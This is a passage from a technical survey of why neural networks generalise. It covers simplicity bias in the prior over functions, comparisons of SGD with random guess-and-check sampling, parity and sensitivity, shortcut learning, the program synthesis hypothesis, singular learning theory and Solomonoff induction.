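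A larger weight spread changes the starting point of gradient descent as well as the prior, so either could worsen generalisation. ReLU networks help separate the two effects because their prior barely changes with the spread. According to the authors' replies in the journal's *Peer Review File*, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy still generalised well at large spreads, which suggests that a wide starting distribution does not worsen generalisation by itself. With squared error, however, ReLU networks generalised worse as the spread grew, so something other than the prior must be responsible in that case.

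The image experiments gave similar results in less detail. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with both the weight spread and the number of layers. They measured complexity by the share of images that lie close to an input with a different label, and on MNIST a larger spread again shifted the prior towards complex functions. When they made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, the difference between strongly and weakly biased networks shrank. These systems are too big for the calculation above, so the argument for images relies on their similarity to the 7-bit case.

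### What the reviewers disputed

One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* rejected the paper in both rounds, objecting mainly that nobody uses ten layers of 40 units on seven binary inputs. The researchers compared their system to the Ising model, a deliberately simple model that physicists use to study real magnets. They pointed out that their network can express all 2^128 functions, so it could overfit. They also added a test with 128 input bits. In that test, an ordinary network generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and a network with a slightly larger weight spread did not generalise at all. This answers the complaint about size, but the data are still artificial.

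Another reviewer doubted that generalisation still needed explaining. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and theorists can already calculate how well these methods generalise. Their error is low when the target combines a few patterns that the kernel weights heavily. The authors replied that these formulas give the size of the error but don't explain why real tasks suit the kernel, and that an explanation must also cover the functions a network could have learned but didn't. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication. The simplicity account has a similar gap, because it depends on real tasks being simple enough to suit the learner.

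### How much does the optimiser add?

Many researchers attribute generalisation to gradient descent itself. The preprint by Mingard and colleagues cites a well-known result about linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the data, many such boundaries fit, and SGD converges to the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. If something similar happens in deep networks, training would select functions that generalise well whatever the prior.

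Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested whether gradients are necessary by training networks with several methods that do not use them. With few training examples, where such methods are most practical, they obtained test accuracy comparable to SGD's. One of the methods, "guess and check", draws random weights until a network fits the training set, so it samples the Bayesian posterior directly, without needing a Gaussian process.

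Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed the similarity between SGD and guess and check to poor initialisation of SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then vanish, and training effectively stops with a small margin. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

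They also started SGD from random networks that already fit the training images. Further training improved accuracy in almost all cases, so SGD was moving from typical solutions to better and rarer ones.

How large the optimiser's share looks depends on the yardstick. Coin flips would score 50% on this task, so random sampling accounts for about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which SGD beats chance. But SGD also removes nearly four fifths of the errors that random sampling leaves. The comparison changes again with more data:

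| Task | Training examples | Error of random sampling | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 7 (Peleg and Hein) | 16 | 17.2% | 3.7% |
| Ionosphere data (Mingard and colleagues) | 301 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Even and odd digits (Mingard and colleagues) | 10,000 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Even and odd digits, 20% of labels randomised (Mingard and colleagues) | 10,000 | 5.8% | 13.4% |

Part of the difference may arise because random sampling means guess and check in the top row and a Gaussian process in the others. A Gaussian process fitted with squared error must produce outputs near −1 or +1 on the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. The stricter condition excludes networks that barely get an image right, so it may already supply some of the margin that Peleg and Hein credit to SGD. Their own objection is different: the approximation requires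 infinite width, so it does not apply to practical networks. The amount of data probably matters too. Sixteen images leave much more room for the optimiser's bias to affect the result than 10,000 clean ones, which push any reasonable method towards similar answers.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using three architectures and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reasoned that if a change in size affects the results of SGD but not those of guess and check, the effect must come from the optimiser. As networks became wider, the accuracy of SGD improved in every setting, while that of guess and check barely changed. The probability that a random network fits the data did not change with width either. So the benefit of width, at least on these small training sets, comes from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks.

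With more layers, by contrast, guess and check consistently got worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture but don't claim that depth does harm when data are plentiful. The result is consistent with a weaker simplicity bias in deeper networks, since random deep networks also fit the training labels less often.

Networks also seem to learn simple functions before complex ones during training. Kalimeris and colleagues argued this in *SGD on neural networks learns functions of increasing complexity* (2019), and Mingard and colleagues report that several later studies agree, using different measures of complexity. A run that stops as soon as it fits the data would then tend to stop at a fairly simple function. This simplicity could come from the optimiser, because the order of learning concerns the path that training takes. But the prior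 also predicts that training will end on simple functions, so the order of learning isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

### A guarantee for networks chosen at random

Theory has recently caught up with guess and check. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks uniformly at random among all the weight settings that fit the data, which they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Suppose that a small ReLU network of width w and depth d can produce the right outputs, and that the learner uses a larger one of width W and depth D. They prove that with n noiseless examples the share of wrong predictions is, with high probability, at most about

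w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The size of the small network matters here even though the learner knows nothing about it.

The argument extends one by Buzaglo and colleagues, who count exact copies of the small network inside the large one. That works when each weight takes one of a few fixed values, but with continuous weights an exact copy has probability zero. Madhow and Wang therefore count near-copies, in which every weight can move a little without changing the output much. Small disturbances can grow from layer to layer, and allowing for this in general adds the factor d.

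They also cover the case where m of the n labels are wrong. The learner must reproduce these errors, but the bound rises only to about W × (w × D + m) × d / n. To prove this, they add a component to the small network, which produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled input and leaves the other outputs nearly unchanged. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, though, the bound grows with W and becomes useless for wide networks.

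These results prove that a network can generalise without help from its optimiser if a small network explains the data. They don't show that random selection does as well as SGD. The bound gets worse as the large network gets wider, whereas Peleg and Hein found that SGD does better.

### How far the explanation reaches

All of these comparisons concern small networks or simple classification tasks, mostly with two classes. Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to what they call the first-order question of why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. They attribute this to the simplicity bias of the prior together with structure in the data. They treat how to make a reasonably good network better as a second-order question. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and a few percentage points of accuracy can matter a great deal in practice.

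Feature learning is Mingard and colleagues' main candidate for what the prior leaves out. During training, a network of finite width changes its internal representation of the inputs. The standard infinite-width models behind the Gaussian process keep that representation fixed and only learn how to combine its parts. Because these models still generalise reasonably well, Mingard and colleagues treat feature learning as a second-order effect, but they expect it to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

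They think the balance is different for large language models. They write that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser induces in addition to the simplicity bias at initialisation, though the initial bias may also be important. Counting functions is unlikely to show how much each bias contributes, because doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

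## Is what a network finds simple also short as code?

Some functions that networks rarely find have very short programs. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. In most programming languages, one line can compute it by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after division by two. But a network with random weights almost never computes parity, and trained networks have trouble learning it. In other cases, such as modular addition, researchers have looked inside trained networks and found something that resembles a short program.

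### Parity

Networks can easily represent parity. For seven bits, seven hidden ReLU units are enough. Each unit adds up the input bits, subtracts its own constant (0 for the first unit, 1 for the second, and so on up to 6), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With output weights of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2, the network's output alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of ones in the input grows. The 40-unit layers in the 7-bit experiments have far more units than this requires.

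Parity is difficult for a network because flipping any input bit changes the output. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits for which a flip changes the output. Parity on 7 bits has a sensitivity of 7 everywhere, twice the average for a table filled in by coin flips, while "copy the first bit" has a sensitivity of 1. A random network usually gives the same output for two inputs that differ in one bit, because the flip leaves most of what a hidden unit receives unchanged. There are 448 such pairs of 7-bit inputs, and parity requires different outputs on all of them, while "copy the first bit" requires different outputs on only 64.

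Frequency is another way to describe the same property. If we write every bit as +1 or −1, any Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of input bits, and the frequency of a product is the number of bits in it. "Copy the first bit" is a product of one bit, while parity is the product of all seven and so has the highest possible frequency.

| Function of seven bits | LZ score | Average sensitivity | Highest frequency |
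|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 91 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical coin-flip table | well over 100 | about 3.5 | usually 7 |

The LZ score also overstates parity's complexity. It splits parity's 128-row table into 13 words, compared with 3 for "copy the first bit". Each extra input bit doubles the table but adds only about two words, so parity would score as highly compressible for long inputs, but at 128 rows it scores as fairly complex. The 7-bit experiments relied on LZ scores, so they can't show whether networks favour short code in a case like this one. Formula length has the same problem, because 7-bit parity written as an OR of ANDs needs 64 clauses that each mention all seven bits, or 448 mentions in total.

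For continuous inputs, frequency means how fast the output goes up and down as the input changes. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2019) found that networks learn slow variations before fast ones, and that fast variations require finely tuned weights. In the seven-unit parity network, for example, when all seven bits are on, the positive contributions to the output add up to 25 and the negative ones to 24. If the positive weights were 2% too small, the output would drop from 1 to 0.5, halfway to the wrong answer.

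Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved a related result for transformers in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* If a transformer's output is sensitive to many parts of a long input, its weights must sit at an isolated point, where small changes destroy the function. Such a function takes up little volume in weight space, and training tends to end on less sensitive ones. They use this to explain why transformers that learn parity on short strings tend to fail on longer ones. (Other theorists have proved lower bounds on what gradient descent needs to learn parity at all, which belong to the comparison of sample sizes in a later section.)

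### Changing the building blocks

Parity would be easy for a network with cosine units. The cosine of π times the number of ones is 1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd, so a single unit can compute parity for inputs of any length. Which functions are simple for a network therefore depends on its units, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better units by replacing the ReLU with an adjustable curve, typically made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the curve held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the curve to improve generalisation, measured on held-out data. They measured complexity only after the search, using total variation, the amount by which a network's output rises and falls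 along a straight line between two training examples.

On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions barely helped. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a widely used smoothed ReLU. But the learned functions clearly helped when Teney and colleagues trained networks to output the class of the same images as a number (the digit 7 as the value 7) instead of choosing among ten categories. ReLU networks did much worse on this task, and more complex networks were more accurate. A program that recognises digits needs perhaps one more line to print its answer as a number, so the two tasks are about equally complex as code, although the numerical one is more complex for a ReLU network.

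Data in tables gave similar results. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small chains of yes-or-no questions, often beat networks on such data. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. A rule like "if the day is Sunday" is very short as code, but a network of ReLUs doesn't naturally produce such a sharp edge. Across 16 datasets, learned curves closed the average gap to the trees. Networks with a separate learned curve for each input column did best and sometimes beat the trees, because they produced sharp boundaries along one column at a time, as trees do. But the best level of complexity varied, and on some datasets simple functions were best and ReLUs did quite well.

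Teney and colleagues also shifted the weights of trained networks in random directions. On one dataset, shifting the weights of the most accurate network produced functions even more complex than the one it had learned. They conclude that the strength of the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an unavoidable effect of SGD. This fits the sampling experiments, in which the prior depended on the type of unit.

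All of these networks were small and fully connected. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which are large networks that match images with text. They argue that total variation can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. They instead use the ratio of a network's sensitivity to coarse image patterns to its sensitivity to fine ones. When they made the activations of one fine-tuned model smoother, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while a version of total variation stayed at about 0.31. No single strength of bias was best, even within image classification. A stronger bias went with better accuracy on images unlike the training data, but less resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes made to an image to cause an error.

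### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Training data often contain several features that predict the answer, and the easiest one to learn may do so only by coincidence. If most photographs of water birds show water, a network can classify the background and ignore the bird. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) used synthetic data to show that networks' extreme preference for simple features can make them perform poorly when the test data differ from the training data.

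Teney and colleagues used a similar test in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph from CIFAR-10. During training, either half was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes, when the digit became uninformative. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the same architecture learned to rely on them instead, but with enough further training it gradually went back to using the digits.

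A preference for short code would not prevent shortcut learning. A program that checks for blue pixels is much shorter than one that recognises a duck, so a search for short programs would find the same shortcut. This problem differs from parity, which is simple as code but not for a network. Shortcuts are simple in both senses, but they are not what the designer wanted.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used description length to predict when a network will drop a shortcut. They treat the network as if it followed the MDL principle. For a model p and N training examples, the expected total is

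L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p)

With few examples, the model's description length L(p) makes up most of the total description length, so the simplest model has the shortest total even if it often errs. As the number of examples N grows, the bits needed to correct wrong or uncertain labels add up, until a more complex model gives a shorter total. The switch should come when N equals the difference in the two models' description lengths divided by the number of bits per label that the more complex model saves.

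For example, suppose that colour gives the right label 75% of the time while the shape of a digit always gives it. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with a model based on colour and none with a model based on shape. If the shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. If colour were right 90% of the time, the shape model would save only 0.47 bits per label, and it would take about 2,130 examples to make up the difference.

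Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. In one set-up, colour was a simple but unreliable clue and shape was fully reliable. In another, they corrupted 15% of the labels, so that shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also added a pattern of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of each image, which revealed which of two environments the image came from, and so which colour went with which label. A network could get every label right by combining colour with the pattern, but only by memorising 100 arbitrary patterns, which take 3,200 bits to write out.

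When Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the clues and the number of patterns, the points at which networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. In the set-up with edge patterns, networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they relied on it less because the patterns became worth memorising, and a network that had learned those patterns would fail in a new environment.

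The main weakness of this test as evidence about code is its measure of L(p), which was calculated by prequential coding. Networks were trained on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and L(p) was the sum of the extra bits that each network needed for new labels compared with the final one. A model is simple by this measure if a network learns it quickly, so parity would count as complex whatever its length in Python. The high correlation therefore shows that networks trade fit against complexity as a good compressor would, but only with complexity defined this way. The theory also treats features as strictly separate, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas real networks shifted gradually and mixed features.

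### The program synthesis hypothesis

Many researchers in AI companies and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) hold the more ambitious view that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning a search for a simple program that explains the data. Solomonoff induction does this in theory by weighing all programs, but no computer can carry it out. According to the program synthesis hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar programs by an entirely different method.

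"Program" here means the effective program, the procedure that training is hypothesized to add to the network. This procedure is made of small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs or earlier results. Every network is also a program in a trivial sense, because a computer can run it. The architecture is like the uniform grid of components on a configurable chip, and the weights are like the configuration that makes the grid into a particular circuit.

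Modular addition is the clearest example. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and take the remainder after division by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs, and a typical experiment trains a small transformer on 30% of them. The network soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the others jumps to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

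Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network does after the jump. It places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles:

1. For a few frequencies k, the network represents the input a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the cosine and sine for a + b.
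3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the scores for all the frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. With a single frequency, the next-best answer scores about 0.998, barely below the correct one. But an answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

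We can compare the lookup table and the trigonometric method by their length in bits. An answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of the 3,831 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits and the full table about 87,000. The trigonometric method needs a fixed set of instructions and a list of frequencies. Specifying five of the 56 useful frequencies takes about 29 bits. The instructions are the same for every pair and would change little for a much larger modulus, whereas the table grows with the square of the modulus.

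Both solutions fit the training data, so the training error can't explain why the network changes from one to the other. The main cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights after the network has memorised the data. This moves the network towards the trigonometric solution, which needs a smaller total weight than the memorised table.

The trigonometric method is still longer as code than "(a + b) % 113", which is what a programmer would write. The network learned to use cosines because waves are easy to build from its own operations and remainders are not. Teney and colleagues found further evidence that the available operations matter. On addition modulo 27, their search found wave-shaped activation functions that let networks learn about ten times faster and with almost no delay. They attribute the usual delay, known as grokking, to a mismatch between the task and the biases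 of ordinary networks. A single activation function optimised for 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5% on a score that combined accuracy and speed, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. But after long training, some networks with learned activation functions lost accuracy again, unlike ReLU networks that had grokked. The researchers have no explanation for this.

Such clean cases are rare. Researchers have worked out how small networks and some parts of image classifiers compute their outputs. For example, a car detector in an image classifier combines detectors for wheels, windows and bodywork. Attempts to do this for large language models usually explain only a small part of the network, and less convincingly. If networks generally learned programs, we might expect researchers to find the programs more often.

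Supporters of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Neuroscientists once applied their usual methods to an old microprocessor running video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and recorded which games stopped working, but learned little about how the chip worked. The chip was running programs, but a single transistor took part in many unrelated operations. On this view, the cases that researchers have solved were unusually easy to read because the networks were small or strongly regularised.

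The reply explains why failures to find programs are weak evidence against the hypothesis, but it provides no evidence for it. The indirect evidence is also hard to interpret. The same network can learn real labels and generalise, or memorise random ones. This could be because training searches for a short program and falls back on a lookup table when none exists, but the prior over functions predicts the same behaviour without assuming that the network contains programs.

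### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay drove the change in modular addition, and theory now ties the size of the weights to program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a transformer that applies the same layer over and over, with unlimited working memory and weights restricted to a fixed set of evenly spaced values. Such a network can run any algorithm. Take the smallest total squared weight with which it can compute a function f, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight squared. As K(f) grows, Musat proves, the ratio of this minimum to

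K(f) / log2 K(f)

approaches 1.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. A weight with only a few possible values stores a fixed number of bits, but its position in a large grid of zeros stores more, roughly the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights. The proof first turns a network into a program by listing the nonzero weights and their positions, which gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program. It then builds a network that encodes a given program in its pattern of zeros, with almost no wasted capacity. If the formula were already accurate at 1,000 bits, a function of that complexity would need about 100 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

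By this measure parity is simple, because one looped network of fixed size can read a string of any length and track whether the number of ones so far is odd. The theorem therefore agrees with code length that parity is simple, while sensitivity rates it as complex. But the theorem describes only the best possible network and does not show that gradient descent will find it. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that if one draws weights at random from a common distribution, such as a Gaussian, and keeps the networks that fit, the resulting mixture of functions probably does not match Solomonoff's. So although low weight can correspond to short code, random weights may not favour all short programs.

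### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory approaches simplicity through volume. Its founder, the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studied models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. The question is how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the fraction of weight space whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, apart from logarithmic factors,

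V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of the permitted error then costs about λ extra bits of precision in the weights.

In a model with one weight w and excess loss w², the excess loss stays below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, this region becomes 10 times smaller. If the excess loss is w⁴, it is flatter near zero and λ is 1/4, so the region shrinks only about threefold. A weight with no effect on the output adds nothing to λ. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters that all matter independently, λ is d/2. Researchers therefore interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters, which in a network can be far below the actual number.

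Watanabe proved that λ governs Bayesian learning when there are many examples. If w0 is the best setting of the weights and L_n(w0) its average loss on n examples, the cost of encoding the data with the whole model is

n × L_n(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. Here m is a whole number, the multiplicity, that counts how strongly certain flat directions coincide. If two regions of weight space fit 10,000 examples equally well and have learning coefficients of 10 and 50, the simpler one is favoured by a factor of about 2^530, leaving aside the smaller terms.

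This looks like description length, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a connection. Let M(x) be Solomonoff's prior probability that the data begin with the string x. Then the ideal code length, −log M(x), is at most Watanabe's expression plus a bounded term.

The proof constructs a single program that imitates Bayesian learning. The program uses random bits to pick a region of weight space and generates a data point from the weights at its centre. It then picks a smaller region inside the first, generates the next data point, and so on. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the log-probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, about 1.64, however long the data is, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the true Bayesian value. Solomonoff's mixture contains every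 program, including this one, so the log-probability it assigns to the data is lower than the program's by at most an amount set by the program's length.

If a network can model the data with a low learning coefficient, then the data have a short description, but data with a short description might still have a high learning coefficient in a given network. The bound for random weights is one-sided in the same way. The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the model never gives any outcome a probability too close to zero.

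Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, removes the assumption about independent draws, so that his bound covers data unlike the training data. Choose any setting of the weights w* that predicts well. Let C be −log2 of the fraction of weight space whose predictions agree with those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. He derives that the total prediction error of a Bayesian learner over N examples is at most

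C + Nε + (the total error of w*)

For example, if a fraction 2^−300 of the weights agrees with w* to within 0.001 bits, then over 10,000 predictions the learner's total loss exceeds that of w* by at most 310 bits, or about 0.03 bits per prediction. The corresponding bound for Solomonoff induction has program length in place of C. C resembles the volume behind the learning coefficient but is stricter, because it requires agreement on every input rather than on average over the training distribution. How large C is for real networks is an open problem.

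Bushnaq then asks whether learning with networks is equivalent to learning with programs, meaning that switching between them adds only a fixed number of bits, as switching programming languages does. He splits this into two conjectures. The first is that a program-based learner does about as well as any network, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The converse is that a network-based learner does about as well as any program with limited running time and memory, apart from a similar fixed number of bits. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A perceptron is a simple counterexample because it can't compute parity.

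The converse, that functions with short programs are also simple for a network, might hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq thought he could prove this but found it harder than expected. For ordinary networks, running time is part of the problem. A network of fixed depth resembles a circuit, and *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* notes that a function can have a short program but no small circuit, because a small program can run for a long time.

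These theorems also leave out much of what is specific to deep learning. Watanabe's results apply to a wide range of statistical models, and Bushnaq's definition of a network is loose enough to include a family of polynomials. A contributor to the discussion in *My criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that a full explanation needs something specific to neural networks. All the results also concern an ideal Bayesian learner, so they apply to gradient descent only to the extent that it behaves like one. The comparisons between SGD and the Bayesian posterior give partial evidence that it does.

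### Does the program inside the network matter?

A more basic objection is that the hypothesis refers to programs when it only needs to refer to functions. Generalisation depends on the outputs a network gives to new inputs. A complete lookup table for modular addition gives the same outputs as the trigonometric method on every input, so the two generalise equally well. All networks with the same architecture are also equally long as programs, because they have the same number of weights at the same precision. On this view, the claim should be that networks favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, with no reference to an effective program.

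Supporters answer that gradient descent acts on a network's weights, and only indirectly on the function they compute. K(f) is the length of the shortest possible program for f, but training has access only to the current weights and small changes to them. Two networks can compute the same function with the same loss, yet respond differently to a small change in their weights. Further training on new data can then change them in different ways. A bias towards simple functions would therefore have to work through the implementations that training encounters.

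Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, make this answer precise for Turing machines (simple idealised computers), though not for neural networks. They replace each entry in a machine's code with a probability distribution over possible entries. The ordinary codes become points in a continuous space of noisy codes, on which one can define a loss as for a network. A universal machine running a noisy code sometimes misreads an entry. For each entry i and input x, Murfet and Troiani define g_i(x) as the number of error patterns with a single misreading at i that make the final output wrong.

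These counts determine the shape of the loss near the code. In a polynomial that stands in for the loss, the curvature along entries i and j is twice the average of g_i(x) × g_j(x) over the inputs. The loss curves upwards in every direction if each entry affects the output independently, but it has flat directions if the effects of different entries overlap. Flat directions tend to lower the learning coefficient, and Murfet and Troiani claim that typical codes have many of them. Two algorithms for the same function can therefore have different geometries, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one even though their predictions are identical.

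The preferred algorithm need not be the shorter one. All the machines in this construction have the same set of symbols and states, so their codes are equally long. The preference depends on how much damage errors in the code would do. One of the paper's example machines corrects errors as it runs, which puts an upper limit on its learning coefficient. In ordinary programming, error correction makes code longer. So a learner that prefers large volumes in weight space may favour a robust, redundant program over a shorter one.

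An account of generalisation must ultimately be about functions, but how a function is implemented can affect whether a learner reaches it. That influence could favour programs that are short, robust, or easy to reach by small steps. The best evidence that gradient descent on ordinary networks favours short programs is still a handful of small cases, such as modular addition, where weight decay was pushing in that direction.

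## How strong is the simplicity bias of explicit program search?

The strength of the bias depends on the search procedure. A search that tries programs in order of length has the strongest possible bias toward short code. Evolutionary searches often have little bias toward short code, and their programs tend to grow longer. When a language model writes the candidate programs, most of the bias comes from that model and is toward familiar code rather than short code.

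### The ideal

Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal version in 1964. His prior gives a string x the probability

M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely extend another one on the list.) To predict the next bit, the learner compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1).

The total prediction loss of Solomonoff's learner is bounded, as it is for the Bayesian learners in the previous section. In Sterkenburg's form of the bound, this loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log2 of that predictor's weight, which is L for a program of L bits. Guessing 64 binary labels by coin flips gives a loss of 64 bits. If a 20-bit rule produced the labels, Solomonoff's learner loses at most 20 bits in total. If the rule takes 200 bits to write, the bound is 200 bits, which is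 higher than the loss from guessing.

No computer can make these predictions exactly. Sterkenburg shows why by adapting an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never settles on the right answers, but the sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor. So no computable predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence.

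Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, deals with programs that run for too long. It runs all programs in turns and gives a program of L bits a share of about 2^−L of the total time. If that program needs t steps to produce a correct answer, the search finds it after about 2^L × t steps. This amounts to ranking programs by

L + log2(t)

A 20-bit program that needs a million steps scores about 40, while a 30-bit program that needs 100 steps scores about 37. Levin search would find the longer program about ten times sooner.

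### Shortest first

Length-first enumeration never accepts a longer program when a shorter one fits the training data. Solomonoff's prior has a slope of a = 1 in the formula 2^(−aK), whereas enumeration behaves as if a were infinite.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give the standard Occam bound for this method. Suppose that a program of L symbols from an alphabet Σ computes the true rule. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program that the search returns has an error on new inputs of at most

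[L × ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)] / m

after m examples. The proof works by counting. A program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are |Σ|^L strings of L symbols. Once e^(−εm) is far smaller than 1/|Σ|^L, probably none of the bad programs fits.

The required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to L, but the number of candidates grows exponentially. With the 128 ASCII characters, there are already 128^10, or about 1.2 × 10^21, strings of ten characters. Two Python expressions for an input x of any length show the difference:

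| Program | Characters | Examples for 10% error with 95% confidence | Strings to try | Time at a billion strings per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x[0] (copy the first bit) | 4 | about 260 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 0.3 seconds |
| sum(x)%2 (parity) | 8 | about 470 | 7.3 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| Any ten-character program | 10 | about 570 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 38,000 years |

A network with random weights almost never computes parity. In a search that enumerates programs, the program for parity is only four characters longer than the one for copying a bit, but those four characters multiply the search time by about 270 million.

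The proof of this guarantee works for any list of programs fixed before seeing the data, even one that doesn't put short programs first. The error bound depends on how far down the list the search must go. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for randomly drawn networks, with ln(1/p) in place of L × ln|Σ|.

### Random code without a length penalty

Random code can favour simple functions even if nothing penalises length. The best-studied example is the random and/or tree, a formula that combines inputs and negated inputs with AND and OR. Formulas chosen uniformly from all those of a given size still favour simple functions as that size grows without limit.

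In fact they mostly compute simple ones. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, proved that the probability of a function f of n inputs approaches a limit of order

1 / n^L(f)

where L(f) is the number of nodes in the smallest tree for f, counting both connectives and leaves. By convention, L is 0 for a constant function and 2 for a single input. "Copy the first bit" therefore has a probability of order 1/n². The XOR of two bits, which is 1 when they differ, needs seven nodes and has a probability of order 1/n^7. With 100 inputs, this makes XOR about ten billion times rarer than copying a bit, leaving aside constant factors.

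Kozik had found a similar law for trees in which every connective joins exactly two branches. The probability for these trees is of order 1/n^(ℓ+1), where ℓ is the number of leaves in the smallest tree. This is close to Solomonoff's weighting, which gives a formula of b bits a weight of 2^(−b). Naming one of n inputs takes log2(n) bits, so for large n a formula with ℓ leaves takes roughly ℓ × log2(n) bits to write down and has a weight of about 1/n^ℓ.

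The mechanism resembles the one in wide networks, where many weights have no effect on the output. Daxner and colleagues treat the large trees for f as expansions of its smallest trees, with extra branches that leave the function unchanged. For example, an OR node with both x1 and "not x1" as children is always true, whatever its other children are. Only a few nodes have to be exactly right, and the irrelevant branches can be almost anything. However, the theorem keeps f fixed while the number of inputs grows, so it gives no figures to compare with the network experiments on seven bits.

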